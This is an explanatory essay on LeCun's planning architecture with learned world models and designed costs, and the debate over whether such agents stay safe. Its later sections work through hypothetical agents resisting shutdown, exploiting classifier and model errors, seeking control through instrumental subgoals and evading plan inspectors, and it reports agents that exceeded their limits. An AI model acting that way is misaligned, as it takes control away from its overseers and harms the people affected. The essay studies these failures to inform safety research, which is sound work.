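# How planning agents with learned world models and cost functions can pursue unintended goals

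## How an agent plans with a learned world model and a cost module

A planning agent predicts the outcomes of many possible courses of action and carries out the one with the best predicted score. It needs a world model, which predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. It also needs a cost, which is a number computed from a state. The agent tries to minimize this number. A reward, the more familiar term in machine learning, is a cost with the sign reversed. Control engineers have planned with hand-written models since the 1950s. More recent agents learn the model from data, and some proposals have them learn part of the cost as well.

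The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was also Meta's chief AI scientist when he wrote it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a complete architecture for an agent that learns how the world works largely by watching it and then acts by planning. LeCun called it a position paper and said that almost all of its ideas had appeared before in some form; his contribution was a way to fit them together.

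### The six modules

Suppose a household robot's only task is to carry a mug of coffee from the kitchen counter to the living-room table. LeCun's design divides the work among six modules.

The perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the current state, such as where the mug stands and whether a chair blocks the door. The world model estimates what the sensors miss and predicts how the state will change under a given series of actions. Researchers use the term "world model" in many ways, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what such a model should predict. Planning needs only the narrow kind LeCun describes in LeCun and Manyika's published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

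The cost module assigns a cost to the present state and to the states that the world model predicts. The actor does the planning by proposing action sequences and searching for the one with the lowest cost. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs. The configurator adjusts all the other modules to the task. For the coffee errand, it would tune perception to mugs and furniture, and set the cost module to assign a low cost to a mug on the living-room table.

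LeCun calls the configurator "the most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. An earlier preview, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), also listed how to train the critic and how to use the memory as unsettled. The full paper, published four months later, gave a basic way to train the critic.

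### What the agent minimises

The cost of a state s has a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost and TC the trainable critic. Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

IC(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + … + uₖ·ICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁·TC₁(s) + … + vₗ·TCₗ(s)

The configurator sets the weights u and v, which lets it direct the agent to different subgoals at different times.

Designers write the intrinsic cost terms by hand, and training never alters them. These terms measure how bad a state is at that moment. LeCun's examples of bad states for a robot include overloaded joints, dangerous heat and a low battery. He also suggests social terms that assign a low cost to human company and praise and a high cost to human pain. Such a term can serve as a guardrail cost, meant to rule out plans that pass through unsafe states. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to prevent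 an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", and he warns that giving a configurator elaborate control over this cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to manage. Other researchers dispute that hand-designed costs would make such an agent safe.

An intrinsic cost has no foresight. While the robot still has a quarter of its charge, a low-battery term may cost nothing, even if the robot is setting out on a long errand. The critic fills this gap by estimating future intrinsic cost from the present state. Its training data come from the memory, where the intrinsic cost module writes triplets of a time τ, the state s_τ at that time and its intrinsic cost IC(s_τ). Training then pairs an old state with the intrinsic cost recorded δ steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

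‖IC(s_τ+δ) − TC(s_τ)‖²

If the battery has often run flat after such departures, the critic will learn to assign a high cost to leaving the dock with a quarter charge. LeCun mentions richer versions in which the critic predicts a discounted total of future costs. A discount factor γ slightly below 1 gives each further step less weight. The effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the objective counts, is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

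In LeCun's design, the memory can hold states that the world model only imagined during planning, so an error in the world model can enter the critic's training data. Dawid and LeCun's lecture notes, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), also give the critic a role beyond forecasting things like battery charge: culture, norms and other people influence the agent by changing the critic. If so, much of what a family would regard as good manners in a robot would be in the learned part of the cost.

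### Reacting and planning

The agent can act in two ways, which LeCun compares to the fast and slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. In Mode 1, a policy (a rule that maps each state to an action) produces the next movement in a single pass, without using the world model or the cost module. The robot might steady a wobbling mug this way.

Mode 2 is planning. Perception estimates the current state, and the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs:

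F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor then changes the sequence to lower F and repeats the prediction until it settles on a low-cost plan. It sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors, and the memory records the resulting states and costs. LeCun makes every module differentiable so that the actor can calculate how a small change in any action would affect the total cost, and adjust the actions to reduce it. Where these gradients don't help, he allows other search methods.

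Dawid and LeCun point out that this agent can compute the cost of an imagined state without acting, whereas an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning must act in the real world to find out what reward an action brings.

Planning is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can work on only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore proposes training the Mode 1 policy to reproduce the actions that Mode 2 found. After enough coffee errands, the robot could carry mugs without planning, but its policy would also reproduce any flaw in the plans it was trained on.

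### Predicting in latent space

A world model can't accurately predict every pixel of the robot's next camera image, because nobody can predict the exact steam above the coffee. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses an encoder to compress each observation into a vector, called the latent state, and a predictor to compute the next latent state from the current one and an action. The encoder can drop details that are hard to predict, such as the steam.

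Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper with LeCun among its authors, built a small version that shows the parts clearly. With o for an image, a for an action and z for a latent state, it computes

z_t = enc(o_t) and ẑ_t+1 = pred(z_t, a_t)

where the hat marks a prediction. Each latent state consists of 192 numbers. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted next latent state and the one that the encoder computes from the actual next image. Alone, that objective has a useless solution, known as collapse: an encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes every prediction perfect. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second training term that pushes the latent states to spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

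The training data contain images and actions but no tasks. A task arrives only when the agent has to plan, usually as a picture of the desired result. For the robot, this would be a photograph of the mug on the living-room table. The encoder turns the photograph into a goal vector z_g, and the planner minimises a task cost, which measures how far a plan is from completing the task:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

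Here ẑ_H is the latent state the model predicts for the end of an H-step plan. The same approach works on physical machines. For *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given goals as images and no task-specific training, the system used robot arms to pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had contributed no training data.

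The cost in *LeWorldModel* is much simpler than LeCun's cost module. It has no intrinsic terms and no critic, and it depends only on the last predicted state, while LeCun's planner adds up the cost of every state along the way. Under this kind of cost, a plan that drags the mug across the sofa gets the same cost as a careful one if both end with the same predicted view of the table.

### One planning step

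To find a cheap plan, Maes and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which starts from random guesses and improves them by repeated selection. One planning step goes as follows:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and compute the task cost of its predicted final state.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
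4. Calculate the mean and variance of those 30, and use them as the distribution for the next draw.
5. Repeat until 30 rounds are complete, then return the mean of the last distribution as the plan.

In the first round, most of the robot's 300 candidates would do little more than make it twitch. A few happen to move the mug towards the door, and the planner keeps those. In the second round, it samples variations on them, and the distribution narrows around the candidates that the model predicts will bring the camera view closest to the photograph.

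With 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds, the agent considers 9,000 plans for a single decision. Each plan has five steps, so the world model makes 45,000 predictions. *LeWorldModel* completes its planning in under a second. Each step covers a block of five movements, so a plan spans 25 movements, which would not take a robot from one room to another. Maes and colleagues name short horizons as a limitation. LeCun proposes a hierarchy in which a higher level plans in coarse steps and gives each one to the lower level as a subgoal with its own cost.

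These settings are common but not universal. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) uses released planners with 300 samples, 30 survivors and 30 rounds. *LeWorldModel* uses 30 rounds only for a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, and 10 for its other tasks. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) keeps 10 survivors over 15 rounds, but for one navigation dataset it draws 120 candidates just once. The method does not guarantee the best plan, and it works less well as the number of action variables grows. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) is among the papers that replace it with the downhill search LeCun had in mind.

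### Replanning

After the first step of a plan, the world model bases each prediction on its previous one, so errors accumulate. Replanning, also called model predictive control, limits this accumulation. The agent executes only the first part of a plan, observes the result and plans again from there. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) replans after every action. The planner used by Maes and colleagues executes all five steps of its plan before observing again.

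If the mug slips a little in the robot's grip, the next plan starts from the mug's actual position, but replanning cannot undo a spill. Each new search also uses the same world model and cost function, so an error in either one persists.

### Training a policy in imagination

Developers can also use a world model to train a policy, so that the agent doesn't have to search before every action. They let the policy act inside the model, score the imagined results and adjust the policy until it scores well. The Dreamer systems, a series of reinforcement learning agents, work this way. Once training ends, as Maes and colleagues note, the policy no longer needs the world model.

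Researchers have studied both kinds of agent, but results about one do not automatically apply to the other. A planner searches the world model again at each decision, within a budget such as 9,000 candidates, so it may find an error in the model in one situation and miss it in the next. Training in imagination does its searching beforehand and can return to the same error many times. If the coffee robot learned in imagination that mugs never spill, its policy would carry them carelessly every day, and the finished system would compute no prediction that someone could compare with the actual spills. However, developers can test a finished policy before they release it, whereas a planner works out new behaviour as it runs.

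### Where an unintended goal can enter

Both kinds of agent can end up with behaviour that has a low cost by their own calculation but that their designers don't want. Model exploitation means choosing behaviour that scores well only because the world model is wrong about its consequences. Cost misspecification is a gap between what the cost measures and what the designers want. A perfect world model would eliminate model exploitation but not cost misspecification.

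A planner can exploit a model's errors even when the model is right on average. Tian and colleagues explain that some candidate plans have a low predicted cost because they are good, others only because the model has underestimated their cost, and the planner keeps both kinds. Suppose each plan's predicted cost equals its true cost plus a random error, and the errors average out to zero over all 9,000 candidates. The candidates with the lowest predicted costs will still tend to have negative errors. A longer search gives the planner more chances to find such plans.

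The coffee robot, in a few invented cases, shows where each problem could start.

**The world model.** The robot's training data contain only dry floors, but today the kitchen floor is wet, so the scene is out of distribution (unlike the training data). The model predicts that a sharp turn at full speed will save time, and the planner selects it. LeCun wrote that the quality of a world model depends greatly on the diversity of what it observes in training. His design would let the model predict several possible futures, so that the planner could avoid plans with uncertain costs. The predictor in *LeWorldModel* returns a single future and doesn't indicate how reliable it is.

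**The intrinsic cost.** The designers want residents to be contented, so they write a cost term that falls when the cameras detect smiles. The robot finds that it can lower this cost by waiting beside a framed photograph of a smiling family. Its predictions are all correct, but the term measures smiling faces rather than contentment.

The critic can give a robot an unintended goal even when the intrinsic cost is sound. For example, the designers might write an intrinsic term that rises whenever a resident complains. In the robot's memory, few complaints follow the hours when everyone is out, and the critic learns from this correlation that an empty room predicts a low future cost. The planner then begins to favour routes and errands that keep the robot away from people, although nobody wrote a cost for human company.

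The world model, the intrinsic cost and the critic all receive the state as the encoder represents it. This representation can include too much. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs*, the raw task cost averages squared differences over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each, so every part of the image affects the cost. If the goal photograph shows the living room with the curtains drawn, drawing the curtains may lower the robot's cost just as moving the mug does. The representation can also omit something important. Maes and colleagues tested how well simple networks could read physical quantities from the latent states of three models, and the networks read a cube's orientation poorly from all three. If the robot's encoder likewise lost the tilt of the mug, the world model could not predict a spill, no intrinsic term could penalise one, and the critic could not learn to predict one. LeCun suggests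 training the model to predict variables already known to be relevant to the task, but this would help only if the designers had thought to include tilt.

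## The dispute over whether designed costs would make such an agent safe

LeCun presents his architecture as a route to AI that is both capable and safe. His critics argue that nobody yet knows which costs to write, and that the costs LeCun has suggested could produce an agent that resists human control. They don't reject the design itself, and some expect powerful AI to resemble it.

### LeCun's case for designed costs

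LeCun (2024) made the boldest version of the claim in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, which say that guardrail objectives can make these systems "safe by construction". The argument is that the planner's only aim is a low predicted cost, so whoever writes the cost decides what the agent will try to do.

LeCun contrasts this with large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

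P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1% chance of error per token (e = 0.01), a 100-token answer would be correct about 37% of the time. LeCun concluded that nobody could make such language models controllable without a major redesign. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are safe by design, whereas developers make language models safe by fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behaviour).

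The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token repairs an earlier mistake. A model that checks and corrects its own work breaks both assumptions. LeCun himself now credits AI with proving theorems, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his October 2026 appearance in Seoul. But the case for designed costs can still hold without the formula, because it is based on what the planner does.

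In the slides, LeCun's planner adds a guardrail cost for every predicted state to a task cost for the last one:

F = T(s[H]) + G(s[1]) + G(s[2]) + … + G(s[H])

Here T is the task cost, G is the sum of the guardrail costs and H is the number of steps. If some term in G rises when coffee touches upholstery, the coffee robot would no longer rate a plan that drags the mug across the sofa as highly as a careful one. Because F is a sum, a guardrail penalizes unsafe states but does not forbid them. If a shortcut past a toddler lowers the task cost by three units and raises the guardrail cost by two, the planner takes the shortcut. Designers could increase the penalty or replace it with a hard limit.

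Each level of a hierarchical plan also has its own guardrail costs. LeCun's example is a trip from his university office in New York to Paris. The top level plans using the distance to Paris and makes reaching the airport a subgoal. The level below plans to go down to the street and take a taxi, and lower levels plan the movements. LeCun explains in his conversation with Manyika that higher levels make longer predictions by discarding detail. This limits what their guardrails can detect. A guardrail on "take a taxi", for example, can't penalise a collision that appears only in the detailed prediction.

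LeCun notes that when the world model predicts several possible futures for one plan, the planner could minimise the worst predicted cost instead of the average.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, even from outside the agent, so a guardrail term would stay the same through years of experience. By contrast, further training can change anything that fine-tuning has taught a language model. Other researchers have formally analysed the separate question of whether a fixed module also keeps an agent from tampering with its cost signal.

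The fixed costs could include good impulses as well as prohibitions. Besides the terms for human company, praise and pain, the 2022 paper suggests a low cost when the agent perceives joy in people nearby, as a basis for empathy, and a high cost when it wields dangerous tools. LeCun thinks designers can give a machine something like the social instincts that help most people get along with others.

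LeCun's slides call the common fear that a sufficiently intelligent machine would want to rule "a mistaken projection of human nature on machines". He says that intelligence does not correlate with a desire to dominate, even among humans, and that a machine would have such a desire only if someone built it in. He also thinks people can direct a system that is smarter than they are. In a piece with Manyika, he said that scientists already enjoy working with people smarter than themselves, and that humans would remain the "boss" of AI research assistants that surpassed them.

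LeCun doesn't expect designers to get the costs right the first time. In his slides, he proposes trial and error, with tests in sandboxes, closed environments where a system can do no outside damage. He compares this to lawmaking, which he describes as a long-standing way for societies to design objectives for people and "superhuman entities". Critics have pointed out that people break laws and that governments pass bad ones. The analogy is also weak because a legislature can amend a law when someone finds a loophole, but LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable. Designers could still correct the cost between versions of the agent, as he expects them to.

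### LeCun's statements in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and chairs AMI Labs, which is building world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He therefore has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the approach. His view of its safety has not changed. Brown University (2026), reporting on a lecture he gave in April, wrote that he considers world models crucial to systems that take safe and meaningful actions. An agent can't reject an action because of its result if it can't predict that result.

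LeCun gave the fullest recent statement in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview that Fortune published on October 1. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their intended limits, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and system design. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he called the sandboxes meant to contain them "leaky and horribly designed".

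These agents were not planners with LeCun's cost module, so the incidents neither confirm nor refute his claims for it, but his explanation of them is relevant to the dispute. If an agent does exactly what it was asked to do and breaks into another company's systems on the way, its objective left out something its designers cared about. This is cost misspecification, and Byrnes and other critics expect the same failure from an agent with designed costs. LeCun's explanation also makes sandboxing more important to his own method, because trial and error is only as safe as the sandbox in which the trials take place. He regards building better sandboxes as ordinary engineering.

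He made similar points in Seoul on October 12. 金融界 reports his view that the incidents had exposed flaws in existing security, which better architecture and safety engineering could fix. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the same event, reports that he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity. He said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. He also softened his earlier view of language models, saying that fine-tuning can stop them from giving dangerous answers.

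According to 박, LeCun ruled out the sudden appearance of an all-powerful AI because progress comes gradually and in many separate fields. Much of LeCun's case depends on this premise, because if capabilities grow slowly, designers will see a bad cost function cause small accidents before any system can cause a large one.

### Control as a means to other ends

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, published a detailed critique of LeCun's proposal in 2023. Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how future AI will work, including the division into a world model, a critic and a fixed source of drives. The critique focuses on the intrinsic cost, which the 2022 paper describes in a few passages but not in code.

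His first objection is that the drives LeCun includes for practical reasons give an agent grounds for seeking control, even though none of them is itself a desire for control. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to find the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping others from changing their goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which has a reason to stay in operation because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

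A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen in a planner. Suppose that failing to deliver the coffee costs 10 units, and that the robot's world model predicts a 5% chance that a resident will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the robot can block the switch first, at a cost of 0.1 in time and energy, the planner will choose to block it. In general, a planner will prevent an interruption whenever

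c < p × L

where c is the cost of preventing it, p is its probability and L is the loss it would cause. No term for survival or power appears anywhere.

LeCun's remedy works in this example. A guardrail cost of 1 for touching the switch raises the total cost of blocking it to 1.1, so the planner leaves it alone. But suppose the robot could also send the resident out to buy milk, at a cost of 0.2. The guardrail doesn't apply to this plan, which never touches the switch, and the plan has a lower cost than accepting the risk. The designers would have to foresee this plan too, or write a cost term that detects any form of interference with human control.

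Byrnes applied this reasoning to three of LeCun's suggested drives:

- **Hunger.** A term that rises as the battery runs down gives the agent a reason to make sure that it can always recharge. If the agent predicts that people might refuse to recharge it, it could lower its expected cost by sweet-talking them or by arranging a power supply that needs nobody's permission.
- **Pain.** People can damage the agent or fail to protect it from damage. If it predicts either, gaining control over its situation will lower its expected cost.
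- **Curiosity.** People may not provide enough that is new. An agent with a strong curiosity term would then have a reason to get access to new situations without asking.

In describing curiosity, LeCun told Manyika that a future system should estimate how reliable its predictions are, try actions whose outcomes are uncertain, and correct its model if it was wrong. Infants of about eight months do this when they throw toys from a highchair to see whether the toys fall. A household robot with the same drive would have some reason to tip over a mug. LeCun's list of unsolved problems includes both intrinsic objectives for curiosity and a way of preventing bad plans where the world model is uncertain, and these two aims conflict. Designers might reconcile them by weighting curiosity heavily in a training laboratory and lightly in a home.

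In the 2022 paper, LeCun also proposes a low cost for "influencing the state of the world", so that the agent will practise acting on its surroundings. Byrnes did not single out this drive, but of all LeCun's suggestions it comes closest to rewarding control directly.

One possible reply is that designers could leave out the troublesome drives. Byrnes doubts that an agent could learn enough without curiosity, and he argues that the problem would remain anyway. An agent whose cost fell only when it designed a better solar cell would still have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and people want capable agents for tasks like designing solar cells.

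Another reply is that treating the agent well would make it cooperative, since people also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and many of them are excellent colleagues. Byrnes answers that people also have drives to be kind and to follow norms. A sociopath has the ordinary appetites but lacks these drives, and may return kindness only while doing so is useful. Good treatment would remove some of an agent's reasons to seek control, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to care about people.

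LeCun's denial that intelligence brings a desire to dominate therefore doesn't refute this argument, which assumes no such desire. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, agrees with Byrnes on this point. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he warns that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Such a subgoal would come from planning, regardless of which drives the designers had chosen.

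Instrumental convergence becomes a practical concern only when an agent's world model can predict that people might interrupt it and that some available action would prevent this. The agent's plan or its critic must also look far enough ahead for the interruption to affect the predicted cost. The planner in *LeWorldModel* looks 25 movements ahead and has no representation of a resident's intentions.

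### The missing prosocial drive

LeCun would counter a selfish drive with a social drive that outweighs it. Byrnes considers it risky to build an agent with both and hope that the social drives prove stronger, because people have both and sometimes advance their own interests at others' expense. His larger objection is that nobody knows how to write the social drives.

The paper doesn't specify how a cost module would detect joy or pain in a human being. Byrnes therefore reconstructed a way of doing it, said openly that he was guessing, and invited LeCun to supply something better. His version has four steps:

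1. Record video from the robot's cameras while it moves about, perhaps at random.
2. Pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
3. Combine the ratings into one score, with positive weights on the first four and a negative weight on pain, and train a neural network to predict this score from a video frame.
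4. Freeze the network and place it in the intrinsic cost module, where a higher score means a lower cost.

Byrnes calls the frozen network a prosociality score model. It is a reasonable attempt at what LeCun describes, and it meets the requirement that the intrinsic cost stay fixed while the agent learns.

Byrnes imagines the agent strapping people into beds and giving them endless drips of morphine and heroin. In their delirium they keep praising the agent and thanking it for leaving the drip on. The agent is interacting with humans in their company, they appear joyful, and nobody is in pain. With equal weights, the scene would score 10 each for interaction, joy, company and praise, minus 1 for pain, for a total of 39, the highest score possible. A pleasant family evening might score 6 for interaction, 6 for joy, 10 for company and 2 for praise, minus 1 for pain, for a total of 23.

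The fault in this example could lie in either the questions or the classifier. Raters who answered the five questions literally might give the drugged patients top marks themselves. The classifier would then be accurate, and the fault would lie in the questions, which leave out consent, health and freedom. Better questions would help in that case. If the raters would instead recoil and mark the patients' joy as false, the questions are sound and the classifier is wrong because it never saw such a scene in training. More varied training data would help with that problem.

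Byrnes argues that some failure of this general type is likely, and that nothing in the proposal gives strong grounds for expecting otherwise. He does not claim that the agent would necessarily start buying straps and heroin. Heroin would presumably feel wonderful to him, he notes, yet he isn't trying to get any. An agent of this kind acts on what its critic predicts, and a critic with no record of such situations may not assign them a low cost.

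Several readers suggested repairs. One pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives latent states from the perception module and the world model, not raw camera images. Byrnes agreed this might help the classifier generalise, but it would make the ratings harder to collect, because people can't read a latent state. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label may depend on which of these facts the latent state represents.

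He also saw a conflict between keeping the cost fixed and letting the encoder continue to learn. A vector that represented a crying child last month may represent something else today, and the frozen classifier would still classify it as a crying child. Freezing the encoder too would remove the conflict, but the agent could then never learn to represent anything new.

Another reader proposed training a large model on text and video, then asking it to rate how a person would feel in any situation. Byrnes replied that a model trained to predict the next video frame can't answer questions. He said developers would still have to fit ratings to its internal representations, which is the same procedure with a better starting point. He considered such pretraining standard practice and thought the hard part was elsewhere.

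In his slides, LeCun mentions an alternative called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the cost module learns from observed behaviour to assign a low cost to the courses of action people take. Designers would not have to write down what kindness looks like, but LeCun lists the method among the problems still to solve. The learned cost function would also carry the same risk of error in unfamiliar situations.

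Byrnes doesn't think the task is hopeless. Human brains contain some mechanism that makes most people care about others. He guesses that describing the brain's equivalent of an intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but nobody knows what those lines are. He adds that they might not be enough, because becoming kind may also require growing up in a human body, among humans, at human speed.

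### Why the agent's own search makes errors worse

LeCun's design has to generalise out of distribution in two places. The frozen classifier must judge scenes that its raters never saw, and the critic must predict future intrinsic cost for plans that the agent has never tried. The classifier's errors threaten what safety researchers often call "outer alignment", the match between intended behaviour and the fixed cost. The critic's errors threaten "inner alignment", the match between that cost and what the agent finds attractive in a plan.

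An imperfect classifier, such as a camera that misreads one road sign in a thousand, may be good enough if its errors fall at random. Byrnes argues that the errors would not be random here, because the planner's search favours errors that lower the cost. He calls the problem adversarial, with the agent itself as the adversary. The same effect leads a planner to exploit its world model.

His illustration for the classifier begins with an agent that gets a good score from watching films of happy people. The agent starts to make its own films. While adjusting the settings of an editing program, it finds that certain textures raise the score enormously, and it plays the result in a loop. It has found an adversarial example, an input that makes a neural network give a badly wrong answer. This could become harmful if somebody wants to turn the films off, because the reasoning about switches then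 applies.

To show how the critic could fail, Byrnes imagines an agent that can invent new technology. Some of its possible plans would change the world more than anything in history, and the critic has not been trained on their results. If the critic wrongly assigns a low future cost to one of these plans, the agent is likely to find it when it searches for plans. The planner's calculation would not distinguish this plan from a brilliant new solution.

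Searching over many plans makes a robot much more likely to act on a classifier's rare errors. As a rough illustration, suppose that a classifier badly overrates one scene in 100,000, and that each candidate plan leads to a scene drawn at random. A robot that carried out random plans would reach such a scene about once in 100,000 plans. A planner that compares 9,000 candidates for each decision, like the one in *LeWorldModel*, would find one about every 11 decisions. It would usually choose the plan that leads there, because the error ranks that plan above the correctly rated ones.

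LeCun's preferred search method may find errors even faster. Researchers commonly make adversarial examples by following a network's gradients towards a wrong answer, and LeCun's planner would similarly follow the gradients of its cost module. The planner has less freedom than a researcher who edits an image pixel by pixel, because it can change only its own actions. This leaves a robot arm that moves mugs with few ways to create a deceptive texture, but an agent with editing software would have many.

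One defence is to penalise plans that take the agent into unfamiliar situations. Byrnes sees "a kernel of a promising research direction" in this idea, but he doesn't know how to make it work. The simplest versions would stop the agent from learning new things or doing research, so the penalty suits a robot that carries coffee better than one that people want to invent things.

### Modified designs and other assessments

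Roman Leventov proposed changes to LeCun's architecture in a 2023 reply to Byrnes. He questioned whether a conflict between an agent's own needs and other people's is a defect, since people live with the same conflict and a perfectly obedient robot would be dangerous in the hands of someone with bad intentions.

His main addition is a module he called an altruism controller. It would record how much the social and self-interested cost terms each contribute to the agent's plans, by situation and by level of planning. Some imbalance is normal. When a robot plans the movement of its arm, energy use should matter more than anyone's happiness, but the household's happiness should dominate its plan for the day. If self-interested terms dominated a daily plan in a house full of people, the controller would trigger either replanning at a higher level or a change in the actor's configuration.

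This would give designers a useful warning, since many dangerous plans would presumably show such an imbalance. But the controller would miss the plan to drug patients, because that plan lowers the agent's cost through the social terms and would be recorded as highly altruistic. Leventov conceded that the controller could fail unexpectedly or that the robot could tamper with it.

Leventov also suggested adding parts to the critic that would judge whether a plan met human standards of ethics, epistemology, science and other disciplines. Byrnes replied that he had no idea, "not even vaguely", what code would do this. He said he would be equally lost if only one person's opinions counted, so disagreement among humans was not the obstacle. Leventov thought the approach would need an enormous amount of new science, probably with help from AI. He suggested that working on it would be good practice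 for researchers who will one day have to evaluate safety proposals written by AI.

Leventov also argued that humans have the same weakness. Social media, cults and pornography exploit drives that evolved in a world without them, and he doubted that any change to an individual's design would fix this. He looked instead to governance and social incentives for both people and machines.

Ivan Vendrov had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* (2022), though he was more hopeful about inspecting the agent. The agent plans explicitly, so an overseer who could decode the world model's latent states could see what it was about to do. A separate check could then reject any plan that passed through a catastrophic state. Vendrov acknowledged that a sufficiently powerful agent might learn to model the check and plan around it, but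 he thought the transparent structure gave defenders a big advantage.

He was less hopeful about predicting the agent's behaviour from its design. He argued that simple drives combined with a very capable world model could lead to almost any behaviour, so most of the safety work would have to come after training, in simulations and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. He compared this to self-driving cars, where engineers understand each component but still need massive testing to find out how the components interact.

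Vendrov also expected safety to depend heavily on how much power deployers give the agent, how long they let it plan and how carefully they check its plans. He used a rule of thumb from computer systems that each additional nine of reliability multiplies the cost by ten, so going from 99% to 99.99% would cost a hundred times as much. He emphasized coordination and governance because some developers would be tempted not to pay.

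Byrnes disagreed with parts of this in the discussion that followed. He thought reading such an agent's latent states would be extraordinarily hard, though even harder in other kinds of AI. He also thought Vendrov had given up too early on shaping the agent's goals, since designers choose its drives and its training data. Several other participants worried that training might produce a second, hidden planner inside the world model with goals of its own. Byrnes considered this unlikely in an architecture where each module has a narrow job.

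In the same discussion, under *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, one participant objected to instrumental convergence on the grounds that the configurator keeps changing the weights in the cost, so the agent has no single goal that it pursues consistently over time. Another participant answered that the agent still minimises expected cost at each moment. The coffee example supports that answer, because the agent can decide to block the switch in a single plan under one set of weights. Changing weights would, however, make it harder for an agent to pursue a scheme that needed months of consistent effort.

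LeCun debated instrumental convergence with Russell and others in a Facebook thread in 2019, before he published the architecture. According to a participant in the discussion of Vendrov's post, LeCun cited an article he had co-written for *Scientific American*, which argued that people need not worry about existential danger from misaligned AI. He was more concerned about misuse. The participant thought LeCun was focused on safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly, rather than on giving it the right values from the start.

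If this reading is right, the two sides have partly been answering different questions. Russell and Byrnes ask whether the objective is safe for an agent that pursues it with great skill, while LeCun asks whether people will be able to notice a bad objective and correct it. On his view, an agent with a flawed cost function can still be safe, as long as each flaw becomes apparent while it is still easy to fix. The coffee example suggests a case where this would fail, because an agent that benefits from avoiding interruption may also benefit from avoiding correction.

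### Which premises experiments can test

Researchers can already test several claims in this dispute with small systems. They could build Byrnes's classifier from an afternoon's worth of simulated scenes, let a planner search for high scores, and show the winning scenes to the original raters. If the raters agreed with the scores however long the planner searched, Byrnes's argument about adversarial search would be much weaker. Researchers could also test the critic by carrying out the plans it scores best and comparing the predicted intrinsic cost with the actual cost. Existing experiments directly address whether guardrail costs on predicted states keep the actual states safe.

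Instrumental convergence can be partly tested. A toy world with an off switch can confirm that a planner blocks the switch when c < p × L, but this mostly confirms the arithmetic. A more informative experiment would train a world model on ordinary recordings of people and machines, then test whether it learns on its own that people switch machines off and that certain actions prevent this. A planner using that model can plan to prevent a shutdown only if the model predicts both.

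Researchers can also test Vendrov's hope for inspection by showing people decoded plans, some of them unsafe, and counting how many of the unsafe ones they catch. Testing whether an agent would learn to evade the inspectors requires an agent that can represent being inspected.

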